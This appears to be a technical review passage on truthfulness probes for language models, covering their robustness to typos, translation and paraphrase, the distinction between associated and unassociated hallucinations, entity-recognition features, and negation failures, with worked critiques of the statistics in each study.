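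The decline under typos, punctuation noise and odd word order fits the familiar-wording view, but it doesn't separate unfamiliarity from plain damage. Five typos make a sentence both stranger and harder to read than one typo does. Translation and negation are more informative because they change the sentence without raising its perplexity. Under negation, new probes did as well as on the original sentences. This suggests that the failure of fixed probes on negated sentences is a fault of those probes, and it fits the familiar-wording view, since "is not in" is ordinary English. (P(True) did get noticeably worse under negation.)

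Translation fits this view less well, because it reduced separability more than its perplexity would predict. Either something other than unfamiliarity reduces separability, or perplexity is a poor measure of unfamiliarity across languages. The second is quite possible. Models trained mostly on English tend to split French words into more tokens, and the later tokens in a word are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which keeps average perplexity low.

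### What the slopes can show

Haller and colleagues use the slopes to compare models, datasets and topics. They describe them as standardised, which normally means that both variables have been rescaled by their standard deviations:

β = b · s_x / s_y,

where b is the ordinary slope and s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of perplexity and AUROC. With a single predictor, β equals the correlation coefficient, so it has to lie between −1 and 1. But their tables include slopes of −1.53, −1.76 and −5.30, so these can't be fully standardised, and the paper doesn't state what other scaling they used. Full standardisation would also have defeated the purpose, since a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how fast the line falls.

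The paper also reports inconsistent MMLU slopes for Llama-3.1-8B. With the non-linear probe, the slope is −1.76 in the comparison across datasets and −0.53 in the comparison with correctly answered questions. The first comparison uses 11 topics and the second apparently uses all 57, but this is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, because the paper's per-topic slopes average −1.06 over the 11 topics and −0.79 over all 57. For P(True), the two MMLU slopes are −1.95 and −0.59. The ratio between the two slopes is 3.3 for both methods, which suggests that the units changed between the two analyses.

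Haller and colleagues leave the 1B Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes because its probe started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall. Yet its slope on True-False is −0.71, steeper than the 8B model's, whose probe started at 0.96. The direction of a slope is probably reliable, but its size is not a safe basis for comparing models.

This matters most for their claim that larger models may have more fragile representations. On True-False, the 70B Llama model had the steepest slope of all ten models with the non-linear probe (−1.53). However, a larger model usually assigns lower perplexity to every version of a text, so the same loss of AUROC may be spread over a smaller range of perplexity, which would make the slope steeper. The choice of layers may also have hurt this model's result. They tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from the end, and the last. These cover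 the second half of the 8B model's 32 layers well, but the 70B model has 80 layers, and they tested none between layer 28 and the eighth from the end. The 70B model's probe still reached 0.98 on the original sentences, so the tested layers worked well there, but the middle layers might have held up better under noise.

P(True) gave the opposite result on True-False, with a slope of −0.37 for the 70B model and −0.64 for the 8B model. Later studies of models' answers are consistent with this result. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, changed spacing and similar edits. Averaged over the benchmarks, the most harmful edit lowered accuracy by 7.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 9.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of French prompts, also found that larger models lost less accuracy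 under heavy noise in both model families it compared. These results don't rule out a more fragile truth signal inside larger models, but the evidence for one is weak.

### Differences between topics

AUROC fell much more steeply on some MMLU topics than on others. With Llama-3.1-8B and the non-linear probe, marketing started at an AUROC of 0.91 and had a slope of −0.79, and sociology started at 0.80 with a slope of −0.57. High-school world history started at 0.83, but its slope was −2.04. Professional medicine had the steepest slope, at −2.25.

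Haller and colleagues found that the topics with the lowest perplexity were often not the most robust, as they should have been if familiarity protected a fact. US history had a perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. They infer that more training text on a topic may do little to make the model's knowledge of it robust.

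The differences between topics may have simpler explanations. If the slopes measure loss per unit of perplexity, topics that start with low perplexity will tend to look fragile. Doubling perplexity adds 6 units for a topic that starts at 6 and 19 units for one that starts at 19, so the same loss of AUROC gives the first topic a slope about three times as steep. Electrical engineering started at an AUROC of just 0.64, so it couldn't fall far. The history questions include long passages, which make them about ten times as long as the sociology questions, and Haller and colleagues themselves note the association with length.

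### Damaged names and unfamiliar tokens

The alterations support the familiar-wording view only if they leave the facts intact, and random typos sometimes change what a statement claims. Changing one letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", and deleting one digit turns an atomic number of 34 into 3. The label may then be wrong, or the model may no longer be able to identify the country or element the sentence is about. Haller and colleagues don't report how many of their altered statements kept their meaning.

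Romanou and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, did check whether their own edits preserved the crucial information. A language model judged samples of every edit, and three experts judged samples of the riskiest ones, such as typos and merged words. They found that 99.8% of the cases kept all of it. This is reassuring, but their benchmark questions are mostly longer than the True-False sentences, and in a seven-word sentence a random typo is more likely to alter the one name that matters.

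Models can often recover a misspelled name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers when only the name of the subject changed. Answers were most consistent for minor changes such as a missing accent or different capitalisation, less consistent for typical misspellings, and least consistent for alternative names and abbreviations. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that the model needs to recall facts about a particular person or thing, and these neurons still responded when the name contained a typo. Misspelled names therefore probably explain part of the decline under typos, but not all of it.

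A typo also changes how the tokenizer splits a word, and this alone can lower accuracy a lot. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) kept the spelling the same but split the words in unusual ways. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MMLU with the normal tokens, lost 11.6 points with random splits, and lost 24 points when every character was a separate token. In the same two tests, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct lost 16.3 and 29.1 points, while Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 3.7 and 7.3.

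These results support a version of the familiar-wording view, because the models do much worse even though the text contains exactly the same letters. They also suggest that the problem isn't inherent to language models, since one model of similar size was far less sensitive. Haller and colleagues tested Llama and OLMo models but no Qwen models, so their results may overstate how fragile language models are in general. A more direct test would compare typos in names with equally unfamiliar typos in words like "the". If only typos in names reduced separability, the cause would be lost information about the subject, not unfamiliar wording.

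### Reading only the last token

Both probes read only the hidden state at the end of the statement. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) studied probes for malicious prompts and found that a typo changes the hidden state most at the typo itself, with the effect falling below 15% of that size within about ten tokens. Most True-False sentences are so short that a typo anywhere in them is close to the last token. Local noise there might therefore have hurt the new probes' performance, while the information remained available elsewhere.

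P(True) partly answers this objection. Its question comes after the statement, so the model has a few more tokens in which to process the damaged text, and its scores still fell. But a model's output can miss information that its hidden states contain, as the evidence on translation shows, so the fall in P(True) doesn't rule out the objection. Repeating the experiment with probes that read several tokens, or with one placed shortly after the statement, would help.

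### Translation

Machine translation makes mistakes, and some of them change whether a statement is true. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) gives an idea of the scale: native speakers judged 96.4% of GPT-4's translations of TruthfulQA to be correct. Suppose the other 3.6% all reversed the truth of the statement. A probe that would otherwise score 0.96 would then score

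0.964² × 0.96 + 0.964 × 0.036 + 0.036² × 0.04 ≈ 0.93.

The three terms cover pairs of statements in which neither, one or both are mislabeled. Errors at this rate would explain only a small loss, but Haller and colleagues used a different translation model and don't report its error rate.

Other studies found much less damage from translation. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) translated 50 statements from each of six topics into German, along with their negations, and a native speaker checked the translations. They trained a classifier on English statements only and tested it unchanged on the German ones. Its accuracy was only a few percentage points lower than in English. This is a harder test than refitting, because the classifier never saw any German. Four of the six topics came from Azaria and Mitchell's datasets, and the model, LLaMA3-8B, is close to the one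 Haller and colleagues used most. One difference is that Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart, whereas Haller and colleagues tested nothing before layer 16 in their 8B model.

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues' *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) ran a refit test on a larger scale, with 1,500 claims in eight languages and eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a new linear probe for each language and chose the best layer for each. The average AUROC was 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other seven languages. Part of this small gap may come from the text rather than the models. Some of the translations were clumsy because the dataset fills in sentence templates without adjusting the grammar.

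Ahmad and colleagues' most striking case is a 3B Llama model tested in Arabic. When asked whether claims were true, the model gave verdicts with an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, but a probe on its hidden states scored 0.871. The researchers then shifted and rotated the Arabic hidden states to line up with the English ones for the same claims, and the AUROC of the model's own verdicts rose to 0.841. Apparently the hidden states already contained the information, but in a form that the last part of the model couldn't use well.

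The two refit tests differ. Ahmad and colleagues put each claim inside a question that asks whether it is true, and read the hidden state just before the model answers. The question may lead the model to judge a claim that it wouldn't judge if it were only reading the sentence. Ahmad and colleagues also didn't test French or Spanish, the languages Haller and colleagues used. Still, it now seems unlikely that the truth signal generally collapses under translation, and the large loss that Haller and colleagues found is probably due in part to their layers, their translations or their choice of token. Studies of models' answers also support this view. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 models on professional translations of TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and found smaller differences between languages than expected.

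### Natural rewording

Haller and colleagues concede that some of their alterations are unnatural. For example, users rarely type a stray punctuation mark every five characters. They added this noise to make the text unfamiliar, not to imitate real use. They would have preferred to rephrase statements in normal but less common language, which they found hard to automate without changing the meaning.

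Work from 2026 has tested natural rewording, though mostly by its effect on models' answers. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase benchmark questions in three ways. The most harmful kind of paraphrase did not lower the two Llama 3.1 models' scores on average, and it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 5.7. Typos and similar edits lowered the same models' scores by 6 to 10 points. They caution that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by using more standard wording, whereas a test of unfamiliar wording needs less standard wording.

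Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to rephrase factual questions and rewarded it when the answer became wrong but another language model judged that the meaning had stayed the same. Among TruthfulQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, a single paraphrase produced a wrong answer 55% of the time. For GPT-5 the figure was 6%, or 15% if any one of five paraphrases counted. The paraphrases that caused wrong answers were not noticeably longer or more complex than the others. Fluent rewording can therefore make a model give a wrong answer about a fact it seemed to know, though this is much rarer in the stronger model. Because these paraphrases came from a system trained to find failures, an average user's rewording should cause fewer errors.

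The familiar-wording view still lacks a test in which a new probe is trained on natural paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) comes closest. In models trained to give wrong answers, a direction found on the original TruthfulQA questions separated the two classes almost perfectly on those questions, but its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. This transfer test shows that the direction depended heavily on the wording of the questions, but a new probe trained on the paraphrases might still have separated the classes.

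## The view that hidden states record recall and not truth

A model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace may have reached that answer by the same steps that produce its correct answers. Cheang and colleagues argue that many errors arise this way. If they are right, a probe that seems to detect falsehood actually detects when the model had little to recall.

### How a model recalls a fact

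The argument builds on the account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using prompts like "Beats Music is owned by". Each prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

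In the first step, called enrichment, the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name accumulates information about the subject in the early layers. Geva and colleagues checked this by applying the calculation that the model uses after its last layer to predict a word to this hidden state. For "Iron Man", the top-ranked words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words at this position also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Most of this information comes from the feed-forward sublayers (also called MLPs), which process each token separately. Switching off the early ones lowered the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

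Next, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Then, in the middle and upper layers, the last token attends to the enriched subject and extracts the attribute that fits the relation. To locate these steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%. This second drop occurred in earlier layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

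This account doesn't cover every case. In GPT-2, the attention sublayers visibly extracted the answer for only 68% of the prompts. Other models may store facts in different places. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward sublayers play a key role in GPT-style models, but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. The argument about hallucinations requires only that a model gathers associations with the subject and then selects one, wherever the facts are stored.

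The model can select the wrong association. Obama was born in Honolulu, but he taught law and began his political career in Chicago, so the training data must often mention him together with Chicago. The enriched hidden state for "Barack Obama" probably makes both cities likely answers. The association with Chicago gives the right answer to a question about where he taught law, but it can give a wrong answer to a question about where he was born. In both cases the model enriches the subject, passes the information on and extracts a strong association, without checking the result at any of these steps.

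### Sorting wrong answers by their dependence on the subject

Geva and colleagues looked only at correct answers. Cheang and colleagues extended the analysis to errors, using 12,293 prompts made from facts in the public database Wikidata. The prompts ask for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Obama question is only an illustration. They avoided questions about places because a city, a state and a country can all be right answers. They tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are base models without chat training.

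They first checked whether each answer was correct. A program extracted the name or date from the model's output and compared it with Wikidata. If the two didn't match, or the program found no name or date, a larger language model judged the answer.

Then they measured how much each answer depended on the subject. They ran the prompt again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked, so that the model had to continue "The name of the father of … is" without information about whose father it was. They compared the model's next-token probabilities with the subject visible (P) and blocked (Q), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

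JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)), summed over all possible next tokens x.

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives the first a probability of 80%. The divergence is about 0.01 if blocking the subject lowers this probability to 70%, and about 0.28 if blocking lowers it to 20%.

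Finally, they used the average divergence over all correct answers as a threshold. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the threshold, and an unassociated hallucination if it was below. They counted all correct answers as factual associations, regardless of divergence.

For LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 3,506 factual associations, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. The counts for Mistral were similar. Most errors concerned obscure people. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the most viewed subjects, associated hallucinations made up 14% of answers.

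These proportions may be quite different in stronger models. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that frontier models encode nearly all the facts they were asked about but fail to recall many of them. Fewer of these models' errors should therefore come from never having learned the fact, although failing to recall a fact doesn't always mean recalling a wrong association instead.

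### The geometry of right and wrong answers

Cheang and colleagues compared the three categories at each stage of recall, starting with the norm, or length, of the hidden states at the subject's tokens. In LLaMA, the average norm for associated hallucinations was about 0.99 times that for correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, the ratio was about 0.96 at the first layer and fell further toward the middle layers. In an early layer, unassociated hallucinations also had less of the input to the feed-forward weights at the subject's tokens along the directions to which those weights respond most strongly. Cheang and colleagues infer that the model had learned little about the subjects of unassociated hallucinations during training and a lot about those in the other two categories.

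They then measured how much the subject's tokens contribute to the last token through attention. In the middle layers, this contribution was large for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and consistently smaller for unassociated hallucinations.

They calculated the average cosine similarity between last-token hidden states within each category. In the early layers it was about 0.9 for all three. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. They attribute this to the prompts' shared template, which leaves the last token in a similar state unless information about the subject reaches it. The model's predictions followed the same pattern, with probability spread over many possible names for unassociated hallucinations and concentrated on a few in the other two categories.

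To see whether the categories overlap, they plotted the hidden states from layer 25 with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together where possible. Unassociated hallucinations formed a separate region, while associated hallucinations were mixed in with correct answers.

They later added numerical measures of this overlap, including the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. For LLaMA, the coefficient between hallucinations and correct answers was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.002 for associated ones.

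### Detection and refusal training

If the two categories overlap this much, detectors should have trouble telling them apart. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested the probes on 200 of each, repeating this with five random samples. They also tested detectors that don't use the model's internals. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated hallucinations against correct answers | Associated hallucinations against correct answers |
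|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the end of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every method did far worse on associated hallucinations. For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.92 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.63 on associated ones. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the LLaMA probe flagged 87% of unassociated hallucinations and classified 92.5% of the correct answers in that test as correct. In the test with associated hallucinations, the two figures were 60% and 68%.

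Page views alone, used as a measure of each person's fame, separate unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. The best probe in the first column scored only 0.06 higher. Much of its success may therefore come from recognising obscure people, which fits the recall view well.

Cheang and colleagues also tried refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. They trained LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, with the wrong answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged. On new prompts, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It refused about the same share, 29.5%, of the prompts it had originally answered correctly. It had apparently learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar people.

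A model trained instead on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new prompts of the same kind, and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the associated hallucinations' hidden states, which share no common pattern for the model to learn. But the training was a single pass through 2,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so more training or more examples might have produced a better result.

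### What the labels build into the results

Some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the categories. They labelled a wrong answer associated if blocking attention from the subject changed the model's output a lot. They then reported that attention from the subject matters for associated hallucinations and much less for unassociated ones, which the definition made almost inevitable. By the labelling measure, every associated hallucination depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does.

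The labels probably also sort errors by confidence. If a model gives 90% of its probability to one name, blocking the subject can remove nearly all of it, producing a large divergence. The divergence will be smaller when the model spreads its probability over hundreds of names, because blocking the subject will often leave another broad spread. The associated hallucinations are therefore likely to be errors the model made with confidence, which makes it less surprising that the probability of the answer can't distinguish them from correct answers (AUROC 0.49).

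An answer can also depend on the subject without being recalled. A model that has never seen the name "Giovanni Rossi" could still guess that his father has an Italian first name. Blocking the subject would change that guess, even though the model recalled nothing about the man himself. Such guesses probably make up only a small part of the associated hallucinations, because those hallucinations almost never occurred among the least popular subjects.

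Other results depend less on the labels. The norms are measured at the subject's tokens, before the last token receives information from those tokens, and the labelling procedure did not select on the norms directly. The detection results are more important. The labels do not prevent a hidden state from containing a separate signal that the answer is wrong. If confident errors carried a strong signal of this kind, the last-token probe should have found it, but it scored only 0.69.

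### How much the categories overlap

The geometric measurements are weaker evidence of overlap than the probe. A cosine similarity of 0.2 within each category shows that the hidden states in that category point in many different directions, but it doesn't measure how far apart the two categories are. For example, two correct answers could have hidden states (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and two wrong answers could have hidden states (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The similarity within each pair is −0.8, so both groups are very spread out, but the second coordinate still separates the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

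A t-SNE plot can hide such a direction because it preserves the distances between close neighbours, which depend on everything that varies among the hidden states. In this dataset, most of that variation presumably concerns who the person is. If truth makes a small but consistent difference in one direction out of thousands, the plot may not show it.

The silhouette coefficient was meant to support the plot with numbers, but it has the same weakness. Suppose that two groups of hidden states vary equally in 1,000 independent dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that their averages differ by 4 in just one dimension. The typical distance between two points in the same group is √2,000, or about 44.7, and between points in different groups it is √2,016, or about 44.9. The silhouette coefficient is then about

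(44.9 − 44.7) / 44.9 ≈ 0.004,

which is as low as the value for associated hallucinations. But a linear probe that read the one useful dimension would have an AUROC of about 0.998. A coefficient near zero therefore can't show that two groups are inseparable.

The probe's result counts against a strong, easily readable signal, but 0.69 is above chance. Over the five samples, the 95% confidence interval was 0.66 to 0.72 for LLaMA and 0.61 to 0.65 for Mistral. The true separability could be higher, since the probe had only 2,000 training examples to find a direction in 4,096 dimensions.

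In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, Cheang and colleagues concluded that models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states". That claim is stronger than a result of 0.69 supports. The confidence intervals they later added show that detection is significantly worse for associated hallucinations but still better than guessing. In the version published in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, they make the more careful claim that hidden states "primarily reflect" whether the model is recalling something it has learned, which the evidence supports much better.

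However, the remaining 0.19 above chance isn't necessarily a truth signal either. Every associated hallucination depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. A probe that measured only this dependence could therefore do better than chance by treating the strongest dependence as a sign of error. To see how much better, suppose that half of the correct answers fall below the threshold, and that the rest have the same range of divergences as the associated hallucinations. A hallucination would then always score higher than a correct answer from the lower half, and would score higher than one from the upper half in 50% of cases. The AUROC would be

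0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

This is higher than the probe's actual score, and it requires no information about truth. The kind of question could also help the probe. The last token's hidden state surely reflects whether the prompt asks for a father or a date of birth, so if associated hallucinations are more common for one relation than another, that alone would raise the score. Cheang and colleagues balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers, but not the four relations.

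A better comparison would match each associated hallucination with a correct answer to the same kind of question and with about the same divergence. If a probe still scored 0.69 on these pairs, proponents of the recall view would need to explain what else the probe was detecting. If the score fell to 0.5, the recall view would be considerably stronger.

### Which token the probe reads

Cheang and colleagues use "last token" to mean the last token of the prompt, such as "is" in "The name of the father of Joe Biden is", rather than the last token of the answer. The model predicts the answer from this position, so the hidden state there largely determines the first word of the answer. But the model hasn't yet processed the answer as input. If signs of a mistake appear in the hidden states only after it has done so, a probe at this position can't detect them.

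The choice of layer also matters. The probe uses the last layer, although the plots use layer 25. The last layer's hidden state mainly has to determine the next token, and the model may have discarded other information by then. Probes in the middle layers, or at the end of the answer, could therefore do better. Researchers have tested confident errors in other settings, with more varied results.

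The recall view can also be compatible with the near-perfect probes of Marks and Tegmark, because their models read complete statements that someone else had written. When a model reads "The city of Paris is in Germany", it can recall France and detect the mismatch. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues detects falsehood this way. But if a model answers "Chicago" because Chicago is the association it recalls most strongly, the answer matches the recalled attribute. Comparing the two would then miss the error, even though the same method works very well on false statements from other sources.

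Cheang and colleagues' experiments therefore don't show that a model lacks any representation of truth, because they concern only the model's own errors.

### Features for known and unknown names

If hidden states reflect recall, some of them should represent whether the model can recall facts about the subject of a question. Two studies that don't use Cheang and colleagues' categories found such representations.

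Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few active features from a very large set. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if a model gave at least two correct facts about it and unknown if the model got everything wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. Then they looked for features that were active at the end of the name almost only for known things, or almost only for unknown ones.

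The best features worked for all four types of name and were in the middle layers. One was active for "LeBron James" and another for the invented player "Wilson Brown". The feature for unknown names also responded to "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Typos could affect truth probes in the same way. One extra letter can make a famous name look unfamiliar to the model, which would affect a probe that relies on familiarity even though the facts haven't changed.

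These features influence what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown things. When they added the unknown-name direction to its hidden states, the model refused to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The same interventions had weaker effects on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the effects may overstate the features' role in normal use.

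The features also fit Geva and colleagues' account of recall. Attention heads that extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even when the name was well known. These results independently support Cheang and colleagues' finding that less information flows from unfamiliar subjects to the last token.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in Arabic, where the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering with features for recognised names works on this wrong association too.

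Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for features that predict errors. In the chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B, they read the hidden states after the question and before the answer, excluding refusals. The best feature separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active in sentences about undisclosed or unknown information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". The feature seems to track uncertainty more than familiarity with names. But the test doesn't show that it can detect associated hallucinations, because all wrong answers were pooled and the score could come entirely from errors about things the model barely knew.

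### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The second study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), examined a larger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a replacement for parts of the model from more interpretable features, and used it to trace which features influence one another on a given prompt. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the features' strength in the original model.

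Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, and the model replied that it couldn't say. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

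Artificially activating the known-name and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it express uncertainty. But activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most effects required unusually strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from the cases where their method worked, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

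One of their examples resembles an associated hallucination. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. Karpathy's association with the field is real, and only the claim of authorship is false. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, the model's response was that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

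Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active in the Karpathy prompt. When these features were substantially weakened, the model refused to answer. It seems that the model recognised Karpathy's name and that this suppressed the refusal, even though the model didn't know the answer. As the recall view predicts, familiarity with the subject made a wrong answer look internally like one the model could give with confidence.

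However, the features were weaker in the Karpathy prompt than in the Jordan prompt. If this difference is typical, hidden states contain some information about whether the model knows the particular fact and not only the person, and a probe could use it to detect some associated hallucinations. One pair of prompts can't establish this, especially since Jordan is much more famous than Karpathy and the two questions ask for different things. Comparing right and wrong answers about the same person would be more informative, because the name would be equally familiar in both.

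## Whether a probe that fails on new data shows that the information is missing

The three views explain a probe's failure on new data differently. According to the general view, the truth direction may still be there, but the probe may have learned a different direction. According to the familiar-wording view, the hidden states separate true from false less well when the wording becomes unusual. According to the recall view, the probe was detecting recall rather than truth from the start, so it fails when right and wrong answers involve equally strong recall.

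Negation is the best-studied test case. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's truth and changes almost nothing else.

### Probes trained on sentences without "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30B. They trained it on affirmative statements (those without "not") and tested it on a topic it hadn't seen. On scientific facts, it was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

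About half of the negated sentences were true, so a classifier whose output was unrelated to their truth would have scored about 50%. So would one that called every sentence false because its threshold was in the wrong place. A score of 37% means the classifier called false negated sentences true more often than it called true ones true.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test sentences and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned another property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Researchers can rule out some of these properties with better data, but probably not all of them, because they can train only on statements whose truth they know.

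However, the added data were a weak remedy because the affirmative training sets contained about 16,000 statements, so negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data. A classifier that got every negated sentence wrong would hardly have been penalised.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method on pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, and accuracy was 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of at least 0.97 and negated ones an average of at most 0.035, so it had learned to detect the word "not". The method trains the probe to give the two sentences in each pair probabilities that add up to one, and the probe can do this by detecting any property that exactly one of them has.

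### Two directions and four sentences

Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true from false, but its effect reverses when the sentence contains "not".

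For example, suppose μ is zero, t_G and t_P are at right angles, and t_P is twice as long as t_G. A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative sentences below subtracts (−1, −2) from (1, 2), so it points along (1, 2).

| Sentence | True? | Hidden state (along t_G, along t_P) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Germany. | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
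| Paris is not in Germany. | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. In general, a true negated sentence scores |t_G|² − |t_P|² and a false one scores the negative of that. The probe therefore gets negated sentences backwards if t_P is longer than t_G, is at chance if the two are equally long, and works if t_G is longer. Training on all four sentences fixes this because the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so t_P cancels out.

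In this example, the product τ·p is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A model that represented only that Paris goes with France would therefore produce t_P without representing the truth of the whole sentence. Affirmative sentences can't distinguish this association from truth, because in them the city and the country belong together exactly when the sentence is true.

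Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and tested them on topics they had left out. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative sentences but close to 0 for negated ones. An ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of sentence was about 95% accurate on the left-out topics. So in this model, the failure on negated sentences came from the training data, not from missing information.

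Even after removing both directions, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction they found didn't work on other topics.

### How the two directions change across layers

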